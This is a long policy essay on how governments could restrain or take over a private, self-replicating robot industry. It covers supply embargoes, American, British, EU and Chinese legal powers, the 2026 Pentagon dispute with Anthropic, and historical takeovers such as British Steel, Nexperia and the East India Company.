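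A state, unlike a rival firm, can decide the order in which suppliers fill their contracts. The laws that permit this differ from country to country. In 1942, an American manufacturer without a priority rating or an allotment got no steel or machine tools, whatever it offered to pay. The Defense Plant Corporation also placed about $2 billion of "pool orders" for machine tools before anyone knew which contractors would need them. These orders gave toolmakers the confidence to expand and put the government at the head of the queue. A state worried about a private robot industry could do the same with transformers, turbines, cranes and robot parts, leaving that industry with whatever remained.

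Binder's toy model gives a rough idea of how much this would hurt. Suppose the state stops the group's outside purchases m years after the group begins. If the group can already make every kind of machine it needs, its industry keeps growing on its own, and ends up smaller than it would have been by a fraction e^(−gm). With g at 0.6 a year:

| State cuts off supplies after | Lasting reduction in the group's size |
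|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% |
| 2 years | 30% |
| 3 years | 17% |
| 5 years | 5% |

An embargo in the first year sets the group back by about one doubling, while an embargo after five years has little effect. But if the group still has to buy one essential input, such as control chips or precision bearings, its growth stops when its stock of that input runs out, however large it has become. A state would do better to look for that input than to buy up everything it can.

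The group could get around such an embargo by stockpiling parts, buying its suppliers, or building abroad. The United States makes less than a tenth of the world's machine tools, so American priority orders would leave most of the supply untouched unless Japan, Germany and others cooperated. Washington could still stop machines at the border, but it couldn't stop the group from installing them in another country. And if the state depends on the group's robots, the embargo may also hurt the state's own industry.

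### Would authoritarian states do better?

A ruler who doesn't face elections might find all of this easier. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 episode of Forethought's *ForeCast* podcast, Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian regimes have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether one could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. The natural argument for such an advantage is that an autocrat can hold down consumption for years and invest the difference in factories, whereas voters may throw out a government that tries.

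*Regimes and Industrialization* (Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen, 2020) concludes that industrialization is one of the few areas in which autocracies may have a significant advantage. It uses data on most of the world's countries over 200 years and measures industry by railway freight, energy consumption, iron and steel output, and the value added by manufacturing. It suggests three reasons for the advantage. Autocrats depend on a narrow group of supporters, and subsidies and protection for particular industries are a good way to reward them. Autocrats also worry more about wars and revolts, so they want arms factories and railways. And they can use force, for instance by seizing the land for a factory instead of buying it from thousands of owners.

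The evidence on reinvestment is weaker. Earlier studies found that autocracies save more on average and rely more on physical investment for growth, but Gerring and colleagues describe those results as "not entirely robust". The Loop's *Playing the long game* points out that autocracies dominate lists of the fastest-growing countries over a decade partly because they start poorer and have more room to grow. That advantage doesn't apply to a race at the technological frontier, where there is nobody to catch up with.

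Slow Boring's *A warning sign for America about Trump's personalist rule* reports research that found no clear growth penalty for autocracies, but that doesn't imply a clear bonus either. Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors found that countries that became democracies had about 20% higher GDP after 25 years than they would otherwise have had. Some of that gain comes from spending on health and education, which matter much less to output when robots do the work. Full automation could therefore remove one of democracy's economic strengths while autocrats kept their ability to force investment.

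Binder's sector model gives a way to check how much forced investment is worth. These are the times for American energy output to double, with plant running day and night:

| Share of output reinvested | Buildings take half a year | Buildings take a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 50% | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Raising the reinvestment rate from 50% to 70% saves about two months. Raising it further saves no time, because the limit is then how fast the industries that make capital goods can expand. Halving the construction time saves about a year and a half. So if an authoritarian state has an edge in the early years, it probably comes more from building quickly, without lawsuits over land or power lines, than from holding down consumption. Once the economy has the right mix of industries, the reinvestment rate matters more, but by then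 a democracy could raise its own rate without making anyone poorer.

Forced investment can also go badly wrong. During China's Great Leap Forward in the late 1950s, the government collected households' pots and pans to melt down for steel in backyard furnaces. Much of the metal was useless, and a famine followed that killed tens of millions of people. Local officials had exaggerated harvests to please their superiors. Capable AI might give a ruler better information, but officials who fear him would still have reasons to report false figures to it.

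Democracies have given up consumption when they felt threatened. At the peak of World War II, the United States devoted about two-fifths of its output to the military. In 1941 Britain built about 20,000 aircraft and Nazi Germany about 12,000, although Germany had the larger economy and controlled most of Europe. The best example of mobilization by a dictatorship is the Soviet Union. It moved more than a thousand large factories east ahead of the German advance, and in 1942 it built many more aircraft and tanks than Germany while its civilians went hungry.

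China is the most important case, and its advantage may come more from its factories than from its form of government. It makes more than half of the world's steel and generates over twice as much electricity as the United States, and investment is about 40% of its GDP, roughly double the American share. Its economy is already closer to the mix that grows fastest, so it would need less time for restructuring. In a reply to a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder expected somewhat faster growth in China than he had calculated for the United States, because China's economy uses more labour that machines could replace, but he had found no reliable Chinese data to test this.

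## What legal powers do states have over a private industry?

No general law allows an American president to seize a private robot industry in peacetime. Congress passed one in 1950, as Title II of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for steering industry towards defence. It let that title expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The president still has narrower powers, from making a firm answer questions to taking over its plants. Only Congress could order the compulsory purchase of a whole firm.

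| Power | Who uses it | What triggers it | Payment to the firm | What a court can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information demand | President, through agencies | An inquiry under the Defense Production Act | None | Refuse to enforce a subpoena |
| Priority order | President, through agencies | A national defence need | Contract price | Rule that the order exceeds the Act |
| Export control | Commerce Department | National security or foreign policy | None | Intervene on narrow grounds |
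| Freeze on foreign-linked property | President | A declared emergency with a foreign source | Usually none | Rule that the law doesn't cover it |
| Temporary possession | President | A refused order, in most cases with war at hand | Fair rental | Rule that the conditions aren't met |
| Permanent taking | Congress | A new act and a public use | Market value | Set the price; rarely, block the taking |

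### Demanding information

Under Title VII of the Defense Production Act, the US government can require reports, inspect records and premises, and summon witnesses. An official first has to define the purpose of the inquiry and check that no other agency already holds the data. Anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 and imprisoned for up to a year.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, recounts that President Biden used this power to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. The government has since rescinded that order. A similar one could require a robot firm to report how many machines it owns, what they make and how quickly their number is rising. A firm that uses its robots itself rather than selling them would report few robot sales,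 so officials might have no other way to learn how quickly its stock of robots doubles.

### Putting the government's orders first

Title I of the Act authorizes priority orders. A firm that receives one must pass the same priority on to its own suppliers, so an order for radars also moves the radar maker's order for bearings to the front of the queue. The president can use the power whenever he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and the Act defines national defense to include energy and critical infrastructure. In practice, the Pentagon and other departments issue the orders.

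The Act shields the supplier from lawsuits by customers who have to wait, and the government doesn't owe those customers compensation either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused compensation to a company that had contracted to buy steel plate at a low price before the government ordered the mill's entire output for the war. A private robot firm would be in the same position if a state claimed a year's production of transformers ahead of it.

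Title I also has a stronger power, which the government has barely used since the Korean War. The president can make a capable firm accept a contract it doesn't want, and can allocate materials, services and facilities across the economy. To control a material's general distribution, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs any other way would cause civilians appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats these findings as a condition for using any Title I power, but the statute requires them only for control of general distribution.

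In March 2020, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators, President Trump told his health secretary to use Title I of the Defense Production Act on General Motors. GM was already preparing to build ventilators at a parts plant in Indiana with Ventec, a small manufacturer. In April the department signed a $489 million contract for 30,000 machines, and GM had delivered them by about the beginning of September. A car maker can evidently convert quickly when it has a partner with a working design. But the case is poor evidence about compulsion, because GM never had to choose whether to obey or refuse.

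Most recent uses of the Defense Production Act have involved spending rather than orders. Title III allows loans, subsidies and guaranteed purchases, and the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for the Act's programmes for 2027. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported that the administration used the Act in October 2026 to put $150 million into petrol and diesel production. A state that wanted to build its own robot industry instead of fighting for control of a private one would start with Title III.

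A government can't count on the Act being in force, because Congress has to keep renewing it. Most of it lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. At the end of November 2026, it was due to expire on December 11. A stopgap law that Trump signed on September 2 (Mondaq, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026) had extended it from September 30 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Congress had not yet agreed on the next stopgap when it returned from its Thanksgiving recess, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*.

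A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 but narrow Title I. Under the bill, the president could issue priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This would be a small obstacle, since a president can declare a national emergency by proclamation, but he would have to do so publicly before he could move a transformer order ahead of the private group's.

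### Export controls, permits and emergency powers

The US Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technical knowledge need a licence to leave the country. It can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. Congress exempted these decisions from most ordinary court review, so a firm challenging one would have to show that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

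The US Commerce Department has already claimed authority over AI models. In January 2025 it issued a rule that put the weights of the most powerful closed models on its export control list, but in May, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule. Under US export law, copying a controlled file to a server abroad counts as an export, as does sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States.

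Ordinary permits may matter as much. Mines, power stations and steelworks need permits from federal, state and local authorities, and an agency can slow the industry's growth by refusing or delaying them. Shutting down a plant that is already running is harder, because the authorities usually have to show a violation and give the owner a hearing.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president a broader power once he declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. He can then freeze any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, or forbid dealings in it. A robot firm with a foreign investor or an overseas subsidiary might be covered, but one with only American owners, assets and customers would not. The Act lets the president take ownership only of property belonging to foreigners who took part in hostilities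 or an attack against the United States.

Early in 2026 the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly and struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein connects that ruling to the major questions doctrine, under which judges doubt that Congress meant to grant a vast power in vague words. A president who relied on a general emergency law to run a trillion-dollar industry would probably face the same objection.

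### Taking temporary possession

Two US statutes still allow the president to seize plants. One descends from the National Defense Act of 1916 and applies "in time of war or when war is imminent". The president can order military supplies from any firm able to make them, and can take immediate possession of the plant if the firm refuses or won't sell at a reasonable price. The owner gets a fair rental. The other statute, a section of the Selective Service Act of 1948, doesn't require a war. It covers goods that Congress has authorised for the armed forces, and it allows the president to take over a plant or mine whose operator fails to deliver them.

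Both powers apply only when a firm refuses an order, so the president cannot use them to take the plants of a firm that fills its military orders. Such a firm could deliver every robot the army asked for, perhaps an older model, while using most of its output to build more factories. The statutes were written to make reluctant manufacturers produce weapons, not to stop a manufacturer from growing too fast.

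If the president acts without a statute, the leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills in order to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, 55 days after his order. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had the most influence. He sorted presidential actions by where Congress stands:

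1. Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, and a court will almost always uphold him.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. The action conflicts with what Congress has expressed or implied. The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb".

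Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had passed seizure laws with their own conditions and Truman had followed none of them. Seizing a robot firm that had refused a military order on the eve of a war would fall in the first category. In peacetime, seizing a firm that had filled its orders looks much more like Truman's case, especially since Congress let the general requisition power expire in 1953. Government lawyers would argue that such a seizure belonged in the second category, the "twilight zone", because Congress had never considered an industry that builds itself. Even if they lost, the government might hold the plants for weeks while the case was heard, as it did in 1952.

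The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires "just compensation" even if the government later returns the property. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in 1949 the Supreme Court ruled that the owner's compensation had to include the value of its lost customers as well as rent for the building.

### Permanent ownership and its price

No standing statute allows the US president to nationalize a company. Congress would have to pass a law authorizing the takeover and provide for payment. The Supreme Court interprets the requirement that a taking serve a public use very broadly, so courts would be unlikely to block the takeover on that ground, and the dispute would be about the price. Congress can act quickly against a single firm. The 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market took about six weeks to go from the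 first House vote to the president's signature, and the Supreme Court upheld it the following January.

Just compensation normally means what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. For a self-replicating industry, that could be far more than its plant cost. Suppose the plant cost $1 trillion, and buyers expect it to double each year for three years with no new money and then be worth $8 trillion, the original cost of that much plant. A buyer who wanted a 10% yearly return would pay about $6 trillion today. If the buyer expected only one doubling, the figure would be about $1.8 trillion. A court would have to decide how much of the growth forecast the market believed. If buyers already expected all three doublings, each year that Congress waited would add only about 10% to the compensation. If they never counted on more than the next doubling, the compensation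 would double with each year of growth.

Two rules make compensation easier for the government to afford. It doesn't have to pay for an increase in value caused by its own urgent need, as the US Supreme Court held in 1949 in a case about a requisitioned tugboat. It can also take possession before paying, provided the owner has a reliable way to claim the money afterwards, and by then the industry's output might cover the debt. But the former owners would still receive trillions of dollars, and they would know how to start again in another country.

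### Britain, the European Union and China

British ministers can demand information and impose conditions under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, but only when someone acquires control of a company or an asset such as source code, algorithms or trade secrets. A group that built its own robots in its own factories might never trigger these powers.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much harsher. In an emergency that threatens serious damage, including damage to security from war or terrorism, ministers can make regulations to requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation". The regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them, Parliament must approve them within seven days, and a court can quash them. Parliament can also pass a new law faster than most legislatures. On one Saturday in April 2025, it passed an act that lets ministers direct how a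 steelmaker uses its plant and take control if the company disobeys. A British court can't strike down such an act. The European Convention on Human Rights requires payment reasonably related to the property's value, though not always full market value.

Each European Union member state decides for itself whether to nationalize an industry, and the Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires fair compensation in good time. The European Commission has milder powers. Under the Chips Act of 2023, it can require certain subsidised or specially recognised chip plants to fill crisis orders first once governments have declared a supply crisis. Under the AI Act, it has been able since August 2026 to demand documents about a general-purpose AI model, test the model, and order its withdrawal from the European market. Firms can challenge the Commission's decisions under either act in the Union's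 courts.

China's constitution allows the state to expropriate or requisition private property in the public interest, with compensation. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, once the state has ordered a mobilization, firms must hand over the equipment, sites and materials it requisitions, and the state must return them or pay for them. The important difference from the other countries is that China's Administrative Litigation Law excludes acts of state in national defence and foreign affairs from lawsuits, so a firm could dispute the amount of payment but could hardly stop the taking.

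### What the Pentagon tried on Anthropic

In 2026 the American government threatened an AI developer with compulsion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the military under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, while the Pentagon wanted Claude "for all lawful uses". On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

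Anthropic refused, and Hegseth carried out the first threat, so no court has ruled on whether Title I can force a developer to change its terms. Rozenshtein thought the answer would depend on what the government demanded. If it demanded the same model without the contract terms, it could argue that only the conditions of sale had changed, and the broad wording of the allocation power would support that argument. If it demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude, that would look like an order for a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow. Anthropic could also argue that training decisions are speech protected by the First Amendment.

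The government had more success with exclusion. It used two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results:

- **California.** On August 27 the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing. The definition of supply chain risk in the defence procurement law involves sabotage by "an adversary", and Anthropic didn't fit it. The court also rejected Hegseth's ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.
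- **Washington.** On September 25 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a 2018 procurement law that covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted training restrictions into a model as manipulation, whatever the motive. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling is not a ban across the whole government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

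Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, but it had not decided by November 20.

Excluding a supplier does not give the state control of it, and would barely affect a group that sold nothing to the Pentagon. The contractor ban would hurt such a group more, because it would still buy turbines and chips from firms with defence contracts. The California ruling makes a ban that broad hard to repeat. The courts also took six to seven months to reach these decisions. In that time, an industry that doubled yearly would have grown by 40% to 50%, and one that doubled monthly would have grown at least 64-fold.

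### A firm with factories in two countries

Suppose an American firm called Halden has $600 billion of automated plant in Ohio and $400 billion in the north of England. Its industrial capacity doubles every year, and it has never sold a robot. It trains its machines' control model in Ohio and keeps copies of the weights at both sites.

Washington could make Halden report on its Ohio plants within weeks, and probably on its English ones too, since the American parent holds the records. Forcing Halden to accept a priority order for robots would be harder. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a firm can reject such an order if it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. If it has sold some, it has to accept orders only up to the amount or share of production it sold in that time. The department can override this exemption, but Halden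 would then argue in court that the Act covers only products a firm already supplies. The government would answer that the Act lets the president compel anyone he finds "capable" of performing, and nobody has settled that question. Priority orders to Halden's suppliers would avoid the dispute, but they don't bind suppliers in Britain.

An export control would split the firm. The Commerce Department could stop Halden from sending new control models, robots and technical help to England, without compensating it. The English plants would keep the control models they already had. If they could already make every part they needed, they would match the size of the original firm in 16 months.

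The president could take possession of the Ohio plants only if the company had refused a government order, and the 1916 law also requires a war or the threat of one. He would have no power over the English plants. Congress could get round this by taking the parent company's shares instead of its factories, since whoever owns the parent also controls the English subsidiary. English law has a precedent for this. After Spain nationalized the Rumasa group in the 1980s by taking its shares, the House of Lords allowed companies in the group to pursue claims to their trade marks in England. Parliament could respond by taking the English plants itself. Unless the two governments agreed on who got what, each would end up with part of an industry.

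### Weights, software and machines the firm never sold

Plant-seizure laws, requisition and nationalization all cover Halden's robots, because they apply whether or not the owner has sold anything. Many of the milder powers depend on a sale or a transfer. American priority orders exempt most goods that a firm makes for its own use, British investment controls apply to acquisitions, and the European AI Act generally doesn't cover a model that a firm uses only for internal processes that don't affect outsiders. A self-replicating industry that keeps its machines to itself is therefore outside much of this law until a government is ready to use its most severe powers.

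Weights are harder to classify. The Defense Production Act covers "materials" and "services", and its definition of materials includes technical information connected with the use of a product. The government could argue that weights are part of what makes a robot work, and would have a good case if it had also ordered the robot. An order for the weights alone would be new. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, so the government might have to pay for weights it forced a firm to disclose. Patents give Halden less protection. The government can use any patented design without permission, and the owner can sue for reasonable payment but can't get a court order to stop the use.

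A seized factory is useless without its control software. If the robots in the Ohio plant take their instructions from a server in England, troops who entered the plant would find them idle. Neither of the plant-seizure statutes mentions passwords, signing keys or remote servers. A court might well decide that "possession" of a plant includes whatever is needed to run it, but an order to an engineer in another country would be hard to enforce. The safest protection is for the government to have a working copy of the software before it seizes the plant. In the California case, the government eventually conceded that Anthropic had no back door into the Claude models running on military systems, so the company could not have switched them off in a dispute.

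Older laws also assume that a plant has human workers. Title I of the US Defense Production Act lets the president compel firms to accept orders but excludes employment contracts, so he can't use it to draft a firm's engineers. In a fully automated industry, the workers are machines and software, which the state can take as property. This removes one of the usual obstacles to running a seized plant, as long as the state can get the software. But owners who kept a copy of the software's weights abroad would still have most of their workforce.

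## What happened when governments took private industries over?

Governments that took over a private firm usually had their own people in charge within days. How much the firm then produced for the government depended on who still worked there, where its plants were and who its suppliers were.

| Takeover | Why the government acted | From decision to control | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
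| American railways, December 1917 | Wartime traffic had jammed the eastern lines | Two days | Freight up about 3% in 1918, down about 10% in 1919 |
| North American Aviation, June 1941 | A strike at a Californian aircraft plant | Hours | Back to normal within days |
| Montgomery Ward, April and December 1944 | The retailer defied wartime labour rulings | About a day | Shops stayed open, but managers obstructed the Army |
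| Motor Sich and four other Ukrainian firms, November 2022 | The army needed engines, fuel, lorries and transformers | One day | Secret at Motor Sich, slightly up at the oil producer Ukrnafta |
| British Steel, April 2025 | The owner was considering closing the blast furnaces | Same day | Furnaces stayed lit, at a heavy loss |
| Nexperia, September 2025 | Ministers feared the chief executive was moving technology abroad | One day | The Chinese plants stopped obeying headquarters |

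### Railways, aircraft and a department store

In late 1917 American railway companies were sending loaded wagons to the eastern ports faster than anyone could unload them. President Wilson put his treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge of the whole network. McAdoo pooled the companies' wagons and terminals, cut duplicate passenger trains, and sent freight by the shortest route, whoever owned the track. Nearly two million employees stayed at work and got a large pay rise, and most of McAdoo's regional managers came from the railway companies. Total freight barely grew, so the main gain was that urgent goods got through. Congress promised the owners their average pre-war profit, and the arrangement cost the Treasury more than $1 billion before the owners got their lines back in March 1920.

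The US Army carried out about 30 seizures during the Second World War, mostly to end labour disputes. At North American Aviation, which built fighters and training aircraft, soldiers reopened the plant, most strikers returned within days, and the company regained control in under a month. The Army mainly had to supervise, because the managers already wanted to build aircraft.

Montgomery Ward, a chain of shops and mail-order warehouses, was a much simpler business than building aircraft, but it was much harder for the government to run because its chairman, Sewell Avery, opposed the takeover. Two soldiers had to carry him out of his Chicago headquarters in April 1944. The government handed the business back within two weeks, then seized sites in seven cities that December, after Avery defied more rulings. His managers wouldn't cooperate with the officers, and they still ran the rest of the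 company, which supplied the seized shops. The Army stayed until October 1945 without ever gaining the managers' cooperation.

Ukraine's takeovers came closer to nationalization. Under martial law, the state transferred shares in five firms to the Defence Ministry. One was Motor Sich, which makes helicopter and airplane engines in Zaporizhzhia. The security service had arrested its president two weeks earlier on suspicion of helping Russia, and Chinese investors who had bought most of its shares were already seeking billions of dollars from Ukraine for blocking the purchase. Outsiders can't tell how the change of ownership affected output, because production is secret and Russian missiles have hit the plant repeatedly. Another of the five, Ukrnafta, reported producing about 3% more oil in 2023, but the state already owned just over half of it before the takeover.

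### British Steel

British Steel's works at Scunthorpe has the last blast furnaces in the United Kingdom. In March 2025 its Chinese owner, Jingye, announced that the site was losing £700,000 a day and that it might close the plants, according to Steel Times International's *UK government spends £377m to keep British Steel site operating*. Ministers had to act quickly because a blast furnace that goes cold can be too damaged to relight. In a statement carried by AAP (2026), Jingye complains that Parliament took just six hours to pass the act that gave ministers control. The workforce supported the government, and on the morning of the vote employees turned away Jingye executives who tried to enter the site. Officials then hurried to pay for the coal and iron ore the furnaces needed.

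The furnaces kept running, but at a high cost. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026) put spending at £377 million between 12 April 2025 and 31 January 2026. That is about £1.3 million a day, nearly twice the daily loss Jingye had reported, though the two figures may not cover the same costs. By July a minister estimated the total at £640 million, according to InDaily Queensland's *UK nationalises British Steel in ‘public interest’* (2026).

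The UK government ran British Steel for 15 months without owning it. It wanted a commercial sale but could not agree one with Jingye (UK government, *New legislation gives government power to bring British Steel into public ownership*). A new act received Royal Assent on 15 July 2026, and the state became the owner the next day (Railway PRO, *British Steel enters public ownership to safeguard UK steel industry*, 2026). In August 2025, ministers also took temporary control of another steelmaker, Speciality Steel UK, after it went into liquidation. Thirteen months later, with no private buyer in sight, they announced that the state would acquire it (Eastern Eye, *UK Government to Acquire Speciality Steel UK*, 2026).

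The British government and Jingye are now in dispute over compensation for the nationalization of British Steel. An independent valuer will decide whether the government owes Jingye anything, under regulations that ministers promised for autumn 2026 (SteelOrbis' *UK government nationalizes British Steel to safeguard domestic steelmaking*). Jingye says that ministers refused to pay on the grounds that British Steel had "no value", and it has opened consultations under the investment treaty between Britain and China (Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization*, 2026). Meanwhile, the state-owned company announced around the start of December 2026 that it had bought the assets of a neighbouring rolling mill, idle since 2024, but its board has not yet decided whether to restart it (SteelOrbis' *British Steel acquires Liberty Merchant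 Bar assets in Scunthorpe*).

British Steel was easy to take over in ways that a robot industry might not be. Its furnaces, staff and rail mill were on one site under one parliament, and its owner, Jingye, was losing money. Jingye has fought over compensation, whereas the owner of a robot industry that doubled every year would want to keep the plants.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes more than 110 billion simple chips a year for cars and household electronics. Its factories in Hamburg and Manchester produce silicon wafers covered in chips, and other plants cut the wafers into separate chips, then package and test them. Before the dispute over control of the company, about 70% of its shipments came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control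 Dispute* (2026).

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952, against Nexperia. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) says that the company's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had been improperly transferring technology, money and know-how to a foreign entity. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions while production continued. Separately, members of Nexperia's board went to the Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's division for company disputes. The chamber suspended Zhang, appointed a director with the deciding vote, and put all but one of the company's shares under an independent administrator. Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle* reports that Wingtech, Nexperia's owner, objects that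 the first rulings came "in a single day", on 1 October, and that the judges had not heard its side.

The state and the court took control of the parent company within two days but never gained control of the Dongguan plant. China banned exports of the chips packaged there, and carmakers ran short. Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries then stopped following instructions from headquarters. In Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), headquarters accused them of refusing to pay for wafers, telling customers to pay into unauthorized bank accounts, and misappropriating the corporate seals, which in China authenticate a company's documents much as a signature does. The minister suspended his order on 19 November after talks with Beijing, and China eased its export ban, but the court's measures stayed in force and the Chinese subsidiaries remained split from headquarters.

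Headquarters still controlled some of the software. On 3 March 2026 it disabled the work accounts of every employee in China, cutting them off from Office 365 and from SAP, which handles orders and production, according to Caixin Global's *Nexperia disables China staff accounts as control dispute escalates* (2026). The Chinese unit reported significant disruption, then announced within days that most operations had resumed (The Standard's *Nexperia's China unit says most operations have resumed*). Headquarters denied causing the trouble and said the unit's managers had been separating their computer systems from the rest of the company since late 2025 (Roos, *Nexperia NL denies frustrating Chinese production*, 2026). By the end of August, Wingtech claimed that the unit had its own SAP system fully running and held all of its data.

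Each half has also been finding replacements for the other. The Chinese unit began looking for new wafer suppliers in the last quarter of 2025, and its head told Yicai that Chinese factories had reached trial production by July and August 2026. Zhang (2026), in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, reports an executive's more flattering version, in which the unit went from cut-off to mass production in under 11 months. Both accounts come from the unit. Headquarters has been adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hiring outside manufacturers. This was much easier for both sides because the chips are simple and many factories can make them.

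By December 2026 neither side had won. In February the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation and kept Zhang suspended. A court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029, so any deal to divide the company would need that court's consent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct the business or face fines of up to €300 million, and allowed the court-appointed officials to approach outside investors. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

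The split has hurt both Nexperia and its owner, Wingtech, financially. Nexperia stopped including five Chinese subsidiaries in its accounts on 1 October 2025 and booked one-off losses of $1.18 billion for the year, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Its 2025 revenue fell only 1%, to $2.04 billion, but the split affected just the last three months of the year. Wingtech's sales in the first half of 2026 were more than 90% lower than a year earlier, and its auditor couldn't verify 57% of its assets, most of them in Nexperia entities that Wingtech can't enter.

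### The East India Company

Unlike those firms, the East India Company had soldiers, and Britain took 85 years to absorb it. The Company was a London trading firm with a royal charter from 1600. In 1765, after its troops had defeated the rulers of Bengal, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there. The taxes paid for soldiers, who conquered more territory to tax. The Company had a few thousand troops in 1750, about 70,000 by the late 1770s, and more than 250,000 in 1857.

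| Year | What Parliament did | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent it £1.4 million, capped its dividends, named the first governor-general and his council, and made the directors show ministers their letters on revenue and war | Its trade monopoly, its army and nearly all appointments |
| 1784 | Created a Board of Control, made up of ministers and other privy counsellors, to direct its civil, military and tax policy | Trade and most appointments |
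| 1813 | Opened trade with India to other merchants | The tea and China trades and the administration of India |
| 1833 | Ended its commercial business and guaranteed shareholders 10.5% a year out of Indian taxes | Administration of India in trust for the Crown |
| 1853 | Gave the Crown a third of the seats on a smaller board of directors and opened the civil service to competitive examination | Day-to-day administration |
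| 1858 | Transferred its territory, army and officials to the Crown | A shell that paid dividends until 1874 |

Parliament got its first chance to intervene because the Company ran out of money. A famine had devastated Bengal, a banking crisis hit London in 1772, and the directors had to ask for a loan. Ministers could attach conditions to the money without sending anyone to India. A self-replicating robot industry that covered its own costs might never need such a loan.

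The next attempt, in 1783, failed over who would control jobs in India. Charles James Fox's bill would have given control of the Company, including its appointments there, to commissioners named by Parliament. Posts in India could make a man rich, and opponents feared that whoever handed them out could buy a majority in the House of Commons. King George III got the House of Lords to reject the bill, then dismissed the government. William Pitt's act, which left most of the jobs with the directors, passed the following year.

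After that, ministers had less reason to hurry. They could direct the Company's wars and diplomacy through the Board of Control, while Indian taxpayers paid for its army and officials. The state had few people who knew how to govern Bengal, and a letter could take six months to get there. Parliament also renewed the charter for 20 years at a time, in 1793, 1813 and 1833, so the Company's powers came up for debate about once in a generation.

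The Company's army never fought for independence from Parliament. The Company's directors and most of its shareholders lived in Britain, where the government could enforce the law against them, and its British officers had families and property there. The Company also relied on the Royal Navy and on regiments borrowed from the Crown. Its officers did rebel over their own privileges, most seriously in Madras in 1809, but they had nothing to gain from a war with their own country.

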